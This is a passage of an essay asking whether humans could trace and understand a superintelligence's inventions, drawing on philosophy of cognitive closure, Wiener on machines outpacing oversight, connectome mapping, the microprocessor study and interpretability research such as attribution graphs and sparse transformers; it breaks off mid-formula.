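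The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book on consciousness, asked for a real creature that can understand a question but can't understand its answer. The monkey isn't an example, because it can't understand questions about electrons either. McGinn's paper mentions young children, but their limits are temporary. McGinn also argues that a man born blind can't grasp what it is like to see red, which Dennett considers an assumption. Even if McGinn is right about that, the man could still understand how a colour camera works, because the way it works doesn't depend on what red looks like to anyone.

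Dennett also had an argument against Noam Chomsky and Jerry Fodor, who had inspired McGinn. Both had praised the human ability to parse infinitely many sentences. If people can understand all the sentences of a language, Dennett asked, why can't they understand the ones that state the answers? This argument seems too quick, because a person can parse a sentence without having the concepts behind its words, like the reader who has forgotten what a derivative is.

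McGinn's own reasons for expecting closure apply mainly to consciousness. He argues that neither introspection nor studying the brain will reveal the property that links the brain to consciousness. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) reports that he later suggested that people understand things by breaking them down into basic elements that interact according to laws, and that consciousness can't be understood this way. Drugs and engines can be, so if McGinn is right about how people think, they should be especially good at understanding machines. His argument would matter more if a superintelligence built a conscious machine and someone asked why it was conscious.

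### Using a theory without picturing it

McGinn says that the link between mind and brain leaves us deeply baffled, and takes this as a sign of closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that he confuses two kinds of closure. People are representationally closed to something if they can never produce a true theory of it, and psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. Many physicists say that nobody intuitively grasps quantum mechanics, although its equations very accurately describe how particles behave.

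Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Anyone can count its corners and edges, though probably nobody can picture it. Dragging a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, produces a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners where it starts and 8 where it stops, so the tesseract has 16. The cube also has 12 edges in each place, and each of its 8 moving corners traces another edge, which makes 32.

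Causal understanding depends on having a true theory, even if the theory never feels natural. Being baffled by an invention is therefore poor evidence that humans cannot understand it.

People can also extend what they can represent. Dennett says people probably couldn't do long division without pencil and paper. Boudry and colleagues also point to instruments that turn X-rays and gravitational waves into something people can see or hear, mathematical models of the climate, and scientific communities that understand what no single member does. Because people can combine these aids in endless new ways, Boudry and colleagues think anyone who declares a problem insoluble should have to show that no combination would ever help.

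That demand is hard to meet, since nobody can survey every possible combination of tools. Deutsch made a similar demand of people who believe in limits to understanding, and failing to meet either demand proves equally little. Vlerick and Boudry are more modest, saying in a footnote that they have refuted McGinn's argument for closure but have not shown that human minds are open to everything.

### Whether tools add new kinds of thought

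In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, the physicist David Wolpert (2022) accepts that writing, mathematics and computers have enormously enlarged our abilities. But he isn't sure they have given us any wholly new kind of ability, and thinks they may never be able to. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question, let alone an answer. Wolpert asks whether humans are likewise unable to conceive of some ideas that are as basic as that of a question and as necessary for understanding the world.

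He finds a hint in mathematics. Every proof that people have written is a finite series of statements, each a finite string of symbols from a finite set. Human language has the same form. He thinks it would be remarkably lucky if a tool that people developed for talking round a campfire could describe all of reality. An ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might be just as impressed by how well its descriptions fit as people are by theirs.

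Wolpert also offers a statistical argument. Billions of species have lived on Earth, and every one except ours clearly lacks the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next case will be like all n earlier ones as (n + 1)/(n + 2), which for billions of species is very nearly 1. By this reasoning, humans almost certainly lack those abilities too. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude. The same reasoning would have led to the false conclusion that humans almost certainly can't do calculus, because billions of other species can't.

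His remarks on mathematics are harder to dismiss, partly because they are hard to test. He doesn't identify any physical phenomenon that finite strings of symbols fail to describe, and by his own account he couldn't describe one if it existed. He concedes that his essay is also a finite string of symbols, so it may be incomplete too if he is right.

### What unlimited tracing could reach

Suppose people had all the time, paper and copies of the machine they wanted. They could find any missing facts by tracing how the machine works, and they could cope with its size by writing everything down. They could also follow an irreducible machine step by step, though this would take a very long time.

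A missing concept looks more serious, because people can't deliberately change a variable they have never thought of, though they may not need the concept at first. If investigators could follow each molecule in an air conditioner but had no concept of pressure, they could still work out what would happen if the compressor stopped. They would need unlimited patience, since a kilogram of a common refrigerant contains about 8 × 10²⁴ molecules. Even after tracing the whole machine this way, they couldn't explain it.

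They might also discover pressure. It depends entirely on what the molecules do, so someone could calculate it from their movements, notice that it predicts a great deal, and name it. The same should be true of any variable that matters in a machine whose parts people can describe. The variable depends on the parts, so it ought to be definable in terms of them. The difficulty would be the length of the definition, which might run to millions of pages. People could then use the variable without picturing it, as they use the tesseract.

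If people could trace a machine's workings without limit, cognitive closure would stop them only if they couldn't describe the parts or how they interact. That might happen if the machine relied on a feature of the world that finite strings of symbols can't capture. Wolpert suspects that such features may exist. Without such a feature, people could in principle trace anything a superintelligence built, but they might never finish, or might never find the one variable among trillions that they needed to understand the rest.

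People in that position probably wouldn't know that they had reached a limit. Boudry and colleagues doubt that a limit to human knowledge would feel like hitting a wall. They think each advance would more likely take more effort than the last. An invention that people could never understand would look to them much like one that needed another hundred years of work.

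## The view that only long causal tracing would do, and what brain mapping shows

On the third view, humans would eventually understand an invention by patiently tracing how it works, because it works through ordinary causes no matter who designed it. But the tracing may take decades, and by then the invention may already have done good or harm.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about this delay. He granted that people may eventually comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build. But they might not comprehend it in much less time than the machine takes to do its work, or "even within any given number of years or generations". Their criticism of the machine would then come too late to matter.

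Wiener's machine only has to be faster than people, not more intelligent. A driver at motorway speed covers about 45 metres between seeing a wall and touching the brake, however well she understands cars. Learning makes the problem worse. The draughts programs of Wiener's day reviewed past games and adjusted the weight they gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener thought such techniques leave designers without an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions.

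An off switch isn't enough, because people also have to know when to use it. Wiener compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be healthy but who can't stand because they can't feel their body's position.

He also described a bottle factory that a program runs for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. But this owner already understands bottles, so he lacks only news from the warehouse. Wiener's remark about the sorcerer's apprentice fits the third view better. The boy has enchanted a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. The right charm is in his master's library, but if he had to look it up, he might drown before he found it.

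Wiener gave no reason to think that people would eventually succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares give several in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, a page on their book's website. They think people can in principle understand intelligence itself, though humanity is nowhere near doing so. They argue that people who declare things inexplicable have a poor record. As late as 1903, Lord Kelvin thought that living things depended on a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. They also argue that regularity suggests an explanation can be found. Fire burns in much the same way in many places, which was a hint, long before chemistry, that a single explanation might cover all of it. Intelligence shows a similar regularity. It appears in every human, and roughly the same genes produced the brains of the people who chipped handaxes and those who designed nuclear reactors.

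The record of solved mysteries is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only mysteries that people could solve. The argument from regularity is better, and part of it applies to inventions. A machine that cools a room every day must contain some stable arrangement that people can look for, but it might contain thousands of them. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a large language model, an AI system trained on text, may have no short and complete description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could occur in a thousand places.

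They compare this to a burning log. People may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float west, but they know what fire is and how to use it. Someone might likewise understand a class of inventions without understanding a particular one. Whether that is enough depends on what she needs to know. A general theory of fire is enough for designing a stove, but someone with curtains beside the fireplace needs to know where a particular ember will land.

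### The cost of testing a thousand parts

To see how much the time could vary, suppose a device has 1,000 parts, each test takes an hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Stopping each part in turn to see what fails would take 1,000 hours, or half a year.

These tests would miss any part that has a backup. If either of two pumps can cool the device alone, stopping one pump changes nothing, and the testers will wrongly conclude that neither matters. To avoid this mistake, they have to stop parts two at a time. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and testing them all would take about 250 working years. If some parts have two backups, the testers need to stop parts three at a time. Testing all of the roughly 166 million combinations of three would take about 83,000 years.

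Now suppose the device consists of 50 modules with 20 parts each. A module is a group of parts that affect one another a good deal but affect everything else only through the group's overall output, as the parts of a compressor do. The testers can study the pairs inside each module and then treat each module as a single part:

50 × (20 × 19 / 2) + (50 × 49 / 2) = 9,500 + 1,225 = 10,725 hours.

This is a little over five years, for a device with just as many parts.

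The time saved disappears if the modules aren't real. If a part in one module can stand in for a part in another, testing the two modules together might show something odd, but to find the parts responsible the testers would have to try every part of one with every part of the other, which takes 400 hours. If a tenth of the pairs of modules had such parts, the extra work would take about 24 years. If all of them did, the total would be 499,500 hours again.

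The testers also have to find out where the modules are, and a wiring diagram would help. If each part connects directly to ten others, there are only 5,000 connected pairs, and testing those takes two and a half years. But two pumps can back each other up without being connected, so the diagram shows where to look first but can't replace the other tests.

With 250 copies of the device, 250 teams could test all the pairs in a year. Some inventions, such as a plan for the world economy, can't be copied for testing like this. Larger devices would also need far more teams. A million parts form about 500 billion pairs, and testing those in a year would take 250 million teams. For an invention of that size, modularity matters far more than the number of people.

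### Worms, crabs and flies

For more than half a century, neuroscientists have been tracing nervous systems, which they didn't design. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. The first complete one was of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons.

Gerry Rubin, a biologist who later worked on fruit flies, was a student at the laboratory that mapped the worm. He recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the laboratory had already bought a giant computer for the job when he arrived in 1971. His colleagues took about two years to realise that the computer was far too weak. They instead printed the images on photographic paper and traced the neurons by hand with coloured markers. They had a complete map by 1986, after at least fifteen years of work, at a rate of about 20 neurons a year.

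The map helped biologists work out which neurons the worm needs to back away from a touch. They did this by killing chosen neurons with a laser. But *Through a glass, darkly* (2017), an *Economist* article, points out that researchers still understand much less about the worm's "brain" than about computer chips with millions of times as many components.

The stomatogastric ganglion of a crab, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives its stomach muscles, is an even smaller system that has taken just as long. Biologists can remove it and keep it producing its rhythms in a dish, and they have known most of its wiring for decades. Thirty neurons form 435 pairs, which one person could test in about eleven weeks by the same calculation used for the thousand-part device.

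The arithmetic fails here because it assumes that each part is either working or stopped. Neurons have many settings, and chemicals released elsewhere in the crab's body can change the rhythm, or move a neuron from one circuit to another, without altering the wiring. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of the ganglion and found that very different settings could produce nearly the same rhythm. So someone who knows the wiring and the rhythm still can't tell which settings a particular crab has. If each of the 435 pairs needed testing in a hundred chemical conditions, the eleven weeks would become about 22 years.

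The larger maps are more recent. A fruit fly larva's brain has 3,016 neurons and 548,000 connections, according to Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. In 2024 a large collaboration completed a map of an adult female fly's brain. It has 139,255 neurons, according to Popular Science's *Scientists mapped every neuron of an adult animal's brain*, and 54.5 million connections, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*. The neuroscientist Olaf Sporns said that such a map had seemed "almost like science fiction" when the field began.

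A map of one animal also records that animal's defects. MRC LMB's *Whole brain connectome of fruit fly is most complex brain ever mapped* reports that about 0.5 per cent of the fly's neurons, roughly 700, had grown wrongly. Nobody could have identified them without something to compare them with. People tracing an invention would have the same difficulty if they had only one copy.

In June 2026 Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* reported a map that joined an adult fly's brain to its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. A map of a male fly's whole nervous system followed in September. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) says this second map came from a decade-long partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus, and describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million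 connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives a much higher count, perhaps because it counts connections differently, and says the map took about four years to build. AI systems did most of the tracing, but people still needed years to check and label the results.

Maps of both sexes let researchers trace sex-specific behaviour to a small portion of the neurons, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*.

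Maps have also let researchers predict what neurons do. In 2024 a group led by Jakob Macke and Srinivas Turaga built a computer model of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The connectome gave them the wiring but not the electrical properties of each neuron, so they adjusted those properties until the model could detect motion in films. The activity of the model's neurons then agreed with recordings of real flies from 26 earlier studies. Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled nearly the whole brain, treating every neuron as the same simple device. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube became active. Most of the predictions they tested in living flies were correct.

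This is the best evidence that tracing works, stronger than anything from the worm. But to fill in the circuit's missing properties, Macke and Turaga's group had to know, or guess correctly, that its function was to detect motion.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The MICrONS project, part of a US government programme that cost about $100 million, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex in 2025. The map contains around 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, and the researchers had recorded about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched films. They found, among other things, that neurons which respond to similar images are more likely to connect, but this is far from a full explanation of how a mouse sees.

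Combining a map with other evidence has worked better in a smaller circuit. Januszewski and Jain report that researchers used the wiring of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain to explain how the fish learns to predict what it will sense. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in any vertebrate brain to date, though their own team helped make the map.

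The pace is increasing too. The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 166,000 in 2026, doubling about every four and a half years. At that rate, mapping all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 80 more years. Januszewski and Jain's team and its partners had mapped 25,000 fly neurons by 2020, and at the faster rate since then, it would take closer to 40. These are crude extrapolations from a few points, and a new method could be faster. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes one that labels each neuron with its own strand of RNA, then identifies which labels are together at the connections. Its inventors have used it on just over 1,000 mouse neurons.

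### A microprocessor in place of a brain

A complete map might not be enough even if people could also watch and change everything on it. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers such as the Commodore 64. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, connect, and used this wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run video games.

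Jonas and Kording chose the chip because they already knew how it worked. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and often sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. Its transistors form gates, which form adders, as in a modern processor. Many computer science students learn this. If the methods worked, they should lead towards the same description.

They used the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours". They then damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first picture. The damage had no effect for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped exactly one for 186.

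The chip has no transistors specifically for *Donkey Kong*, though it would be easy to conclude that it does. Its transistors do simple jobs, such as addition, that any game might need. Someone could make the same mistake about a whisk. A cook without one can make soup but not meringues, so anyone who tested only those two dishes might decide that a whisk is only for meringues, when mayonnaise needs one too.

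The other methods did little better:

- Sorting the transistors by their connections produced several "types", some of which did have distinct jobs. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting didn't show how it computes anything.
- Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct role in setting it.
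- Averaging the activity over regions of the chip gave rhythms much like brain waves, which were only a by-product of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal improves forecasts of another, found some real influences between regions. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence of the accumulator, where the chip keeps a running result, on the chip's other small stores.
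- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six signals picked out the chip's clock, and also the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but someone can know that a chip has a clock without knowing how it adds.

Poor measurements can't explain these failures, since Jonas and Kording had a perfect wiring diagram and a record of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording suggest that making the chip do one kind of computation at a time would have helped, as would better ways of searching for hierarchy. Better theories would have helped too. Just by knowing that microprocessors contain adders, they could have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a preprint, attributes the whole failure to the lack of a prior theory about which structures do which jobs.

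The 11th-century investigators of the air conditioner also lacked the concept they needed, which was pressure. With the right concept, the same tracing goes much faster. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) recalls Yuri Lazebnik's question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer traces the parts and draws a circuit diagram, and can then reproduce what the radio does. Lazebnik's biologist gets a hundred radios, removes one transistor from each, and notes that some of them buzz. The engineer succeeds because she already knows what a transistor is for.

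### Replies to the microprocessor study

Some people who heard about the results told Jonas he was "attacking a straw man", according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. But the neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the study expressed something "most thoughtful people believe but haven't said out loud". The critics have a point about the damage tests, since no neuroscientist would study an animal only by checking whether it wakes up. Jonas and Kording accept much of the criticism. They call their use of the methods naive and warn against generalising from processors to brains. But they see little reason to expect the same methods to be more meaningful on a brain, which is far more complicated.

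Other replies propose better experiments. Neuro4ML, a teaching website, suggests recording and changing the transistors only while a player tries to move left, to follow how the chip turns that input into movement on the screen. It adds that damaging several parts at once may be more informative than damaging one, as in the example of the two pumps. *Neuroscience needs behavior* calls the result sobering and asks whether examining the processor is the best way to learn about the processes that govern behaviour. In practice, someone studying an invention should find out exactly what it does, and under what conditions, before opening it.

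Jonas and Kording counted the methods as failures because they didn't lead to the description of the chip taught in computer architecture courses. In reply, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that the field needs a formal definition of success. This seems right. Someone who could reliably make the chip do what she wanted by changing chosen transistors would understand it in a useful sense, even if she had never heard of an adder. None of the methods in the study came close to that standard either.

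In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools on systems they can observe and change perfectly, but recommends artificial neural networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does.

The chip also has real modules, so an engineer could describe it one module at a time and then use the wiring to put the descriptions together. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a similar hierarchy can summarise a brain. So the methods failed on a device that, by the arithmetic of the thousand parts, should have been easy to understand.

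### Knowing when the tracing is finished

People might also complete the tracing without noticing. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, supposes that neuroscientists now know a thousandth of what there is to know about the brain. To learn the rest in 200 years, their knowledge would have to grow by about 3.5 per cent a year, a rate he finds easy to believe. But he expects that neuroscientists would keep asking questions that colleagues had already answered, because the answers wouldn't be in a form that one person could absorb.

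Yarkoni's main example is the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people are free to think about whatever they like. Many researchers want to know its core function, but he thinks the question has no good answer. In his view, the network is a pattern that appears when researchers compare resting people with busy ones, rather than a single causal system. He thinks the real causes lie several levels down and have little in common. If he is right, some apparent failures to understand the brain come from looking for modules that don't exist.

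Yarkoni also imagines a superintelligent 23rd-century network that tries to explain itself to a neuroscientist called Dan. Dan keeps asking for the core principle. The network replies that there is none in his sense, only many engineering constraints that affect one another, and that he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information in mind at once to see how they fit together. It offers him a poor approximation, which would begin with half an hour of background, followed by six or seven years of a special mathematics for less advanced minds.

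The dialogue assumes that no simpler account exists, so it can't be evidence that none does. It also concerns what one person can grasp. The engineers who build microprocessors divide the work of understanding them, and a thousand Dans could perhaps do the same. But this too depends on modularity, because the network's constraints would have to come in groups that one Dan can learn.

### How an invention differs from a brain

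Brains are unusually hard to measure. Researchers have to kill a fly and slice its brain to map it, so they can't test the same fly afterward. Neurons behave partly at random, and a human brain has hundreds of kinds of them. An invention that people can stop and copy could be much easier to study. If it is a program, they could also record everything it does, as researchers who trace circuits inside AI models can. Judging from brain mapping may therefore lead people to greatly overestimate how long the measuring would take. The microprocessor study suggests that they wouldn't overestimate the work of explaining the measurements, because Jonas and Kording could easily measure the chip but still struggled to explain how it worked.

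Brains also evolved, and natural selection doesn't favour a brain for being easy to understand. The small team that designed the 6502 divided it into modules. A superintelligence might have less reason to do so, but people could refuse any device that doesn't divide into parts they can test separately, even if it would perform better. In the example of 1,000 parts, such modules would reduce the tracing from 250 years to about five.

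Neuroscientists have had to guess what the parts of a brain are for. People who ask for an invention at least know what they asked for, and the model of the fly's motion detectors shows how much it helps to know a circuit's purpose. The inventor might also supply full notes on what the parts are for, though people would need some way to check them.

In one respect, brains are easier to trace than a superintelligence's inventions. Fruit flies have hardly changed since neuroscientists began to study them, so a map that takes ten years is still accurate when finished. A superintelligence could replace its inventions while people were still tracing the old ones. If it produced one modular thousand-part device a month, and each took a team a little over five years to trace, people would need more than 60 teams working at once to keep up. At one device a day, they would need almost 2,000 teams,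 and even then each device would have been in use or in storage for five years before anyone understood it.

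## How far tracing has got inside AI models

Training sets the billions of weights in a large language model, so nobody designed its inner workings. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain the model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their causal roles. They are already in roughly the position of people given an invention without notes on how it works.

Researchers also have better access to a language model than any neuroscientist has to a brain. They can read and change every weight and every activation, the number a part of the network produces while it processes a text. If they still can't explain the network, they can't blame incomplete measurements. Jonas and Kording had the same kind of access to their microprocessor, but textbooks explain how microprocessors work, and none explains a language model.

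### Features and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers and then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In most layers, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text, and then neurons, simple units that add up weighted inputs, process the information at each position.

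Trying to find out what each neuron does mostly fails, because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give one suspected reason, called superposition, which is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

For example, two neurons whose activations can be negative could together represent three concepts, though neither neuron stands for any one of them. Concept A could set the pair to (1, 0), concept B to (−0.5, 0.87) and concept C to (−0.5, −0.87). The test for A multiplies the current pair by A's pair, number by number, and adds the results. The total is 1 if A is present alone and −0.5 if only B or only C is. The same test works for B and C, using their own pairs. If all three concepts are present, their pairs cancel to (0, 0), so the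 scheme works only when few concepts are present at a time.

A feature is a pattern of activation that represents something people can recognise, such as Texas, and that the network uses in its computation. A circuit in an artificial network is a set of connected features that together do an identifiable job. These definitions are loose. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy", whereas biologists can say what a cell is.

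### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others as a model produced a particular output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published both papers in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues set out the method, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

The researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the model's neurons. It learns to reproduce the output of the neurons in each layer, but the training penalises it for using many of its units, called features, at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and only a tiny fraction are active at any moment. People can often work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it.

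The substitute is far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues swapped it into a smaller, 18-layer test model, the model predicted the same next token as before in 50 per cent of cases, on texts from which they had removed the easy predictions.

For any one text, however, researchers can patch the gaps by adding back the error that remains in each layer and holding attention fixed at its values in the original model. The patched version then gives exactly the original model's output for that text. Nobody can interpret the added errors, but they show how much of the computation is missing from the explanation.

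With these things fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. The influence of feature s on feature t is

A = a × w,

where a is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "say Austin" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a Texas feature, 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from a "say a capital" feature, 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 from a Dallas feature and −0.5 from the errors. The total is 3, and most of it came from Texas.

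Even a short text can produce millions of such links. A program removes those that matter little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so the researchers group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions.

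### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out the state first and then its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues' graph contains the two-step route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features. The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which looks more like memory.

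The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

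This is a good causal result by the standards of the air conditioner, because someone who knew the circuit could predict what the swap would do, and the swap left the rest of the sentence alone. When the researchers swapped in places that weren't US states, they sometimes needed a much stronger intervention to change the answer, so those features may not fit the circuit as naturally.

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is weaker evidence for the graph than it seems, because the experimental method guarantees it. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, where the method doesn't guarantee a match.

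The substitute network can also misrepresent how the original model works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested such networks on a toy model whose true workings were known. The transcoders could match the model's behaviour while replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links, and the usual penalty on active features could encourage this. The Texas step is fairly safe from this objection, because the California swap confirmed it in the original model. But the direct link from Dallas to Austin is the kind of shortcut that a transcoder might introduce.

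Tracing can also reveal circuits that researchers did not expect. When a model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the researchers expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, but features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before that line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined, though the tools may have missed some.

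### The cost of an explanation

The Dallas circuit is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts (the texts given to the model) they tried. Even in those cases, they had found only a small part of the mechanism. They judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, and they chose which cases to publish.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words. If 30 words take three hours and the effort grows only in proportion to length, 10,000 words of a model's reasoning would take 1,000 hours, or half a working year. The true figure could be much higher, since any word can depend on any earlier one.

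The graphs leave out attention almost entirely. They follow the information that attention moves from one position to another but don't show why it moved that information and not something else. For some behaviours this selection is the interesting part, because finding the relevant information is most of the task.

Models also often have backups, like the device with two pumps. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes to the same answer in almost every prompt. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reaches "basketball" partly through features for Jordan and partly through a general "say a sport" route.

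Anthropic was studying its own product, so it matters that others can check its work. In May 2025 it released its tracing software for use on models whose weights are public (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have since joined Anthropic's researchers in replicating and extending them.

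### A small network explained almost completely

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained nearly everything that a one-layer network did. They had trained it on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after 9 is 2. Their network added numbers in the same way, but on a 113-hour clock.

One way to add on a clock is to turn numbers into angles. Each hour on a 12-hour clock is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2. The network had learned a version of this. It turned each number into sines and cosines, combined them using the identity

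cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and picked the answer whose angle matched best. It used several clocks at once, running at different speeds, so that a wrong answer which looked nearly right on one would look wrong on another. When the researchers removed the parts of the computation that their theory called irrelevant, the network still added correctly.

The network learned to use a trigonometric identity that nobody had taught it, which the researchers could recognise because they already knew it. But this network performed only one task. A commercial language model uses overlapping sets of weights for adding, rhyming, translating and thousands of other tasks, and nobody has explained one nearly as thoroughly.

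### Networks trained to be traceable

People can train a network to divide into parts they can test, as well as refuse an invention that doesn't. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers, the usual design for language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. In their sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

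They trained these networks on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did it well when every other part was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance.

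The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to draw completely. One neuron responds to any opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, attention uses the first neuron to find where the quotation opened, and copies the second neuron's value to the position where the quotation must close. The sign of that value determines whether the network writes a double or a single mark.

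A second circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. It counts opening brackets by averaging over all the tokens so far, so the same number of brackets gives a lower average in longer code. Suppose it writes two closing brackets when the average is above 0.07. After 20 tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 1/20 = 0.05, and a list inside another list has 2/20 = 0.1, so the network closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list has an average of only 2/40 = 0.05, so the network would wrongly close it with one bracket.

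Those numbers are made up, but Gao and colleagues predicted the failure from the circuit and then found it. They also predicted that a stray opening bracket in a comment would make the network close a simple list twice, and it did. The long lists even caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability, which the researchers hadn't traced. This seems to me better evidence of causal understanding than a tidy diagram, because the researchers predicted the mistakes before seeing them.

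A sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary one of the same ability. If an ordinary model cost $100 million to train, an equally able sparse one would cost at least $10 billion. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. They could describe one of the three only roughly.

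They also trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network became much more likely to write the other mark. A second example, about colons, worked less well.

Later work has looked at single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks could be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks. This helps show what each weight does, but researchers still have to work out what thousands of them do together.

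### Words a model is ready to say

Researchers have to build a new attribution graph for every prompt. In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published a tool that takes less work, the Jacobian lens (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). It requires one long calculation for each layer, and researchers can then use it on any text.

Let h(ℓ, t) be the list of activations at layer ℓ and position t in a text. Nudge it slightly, and the activations in the final layer will shift, both at that position and at later ones. The lens averages these shifts over positions and over a thousand texts:

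J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t.

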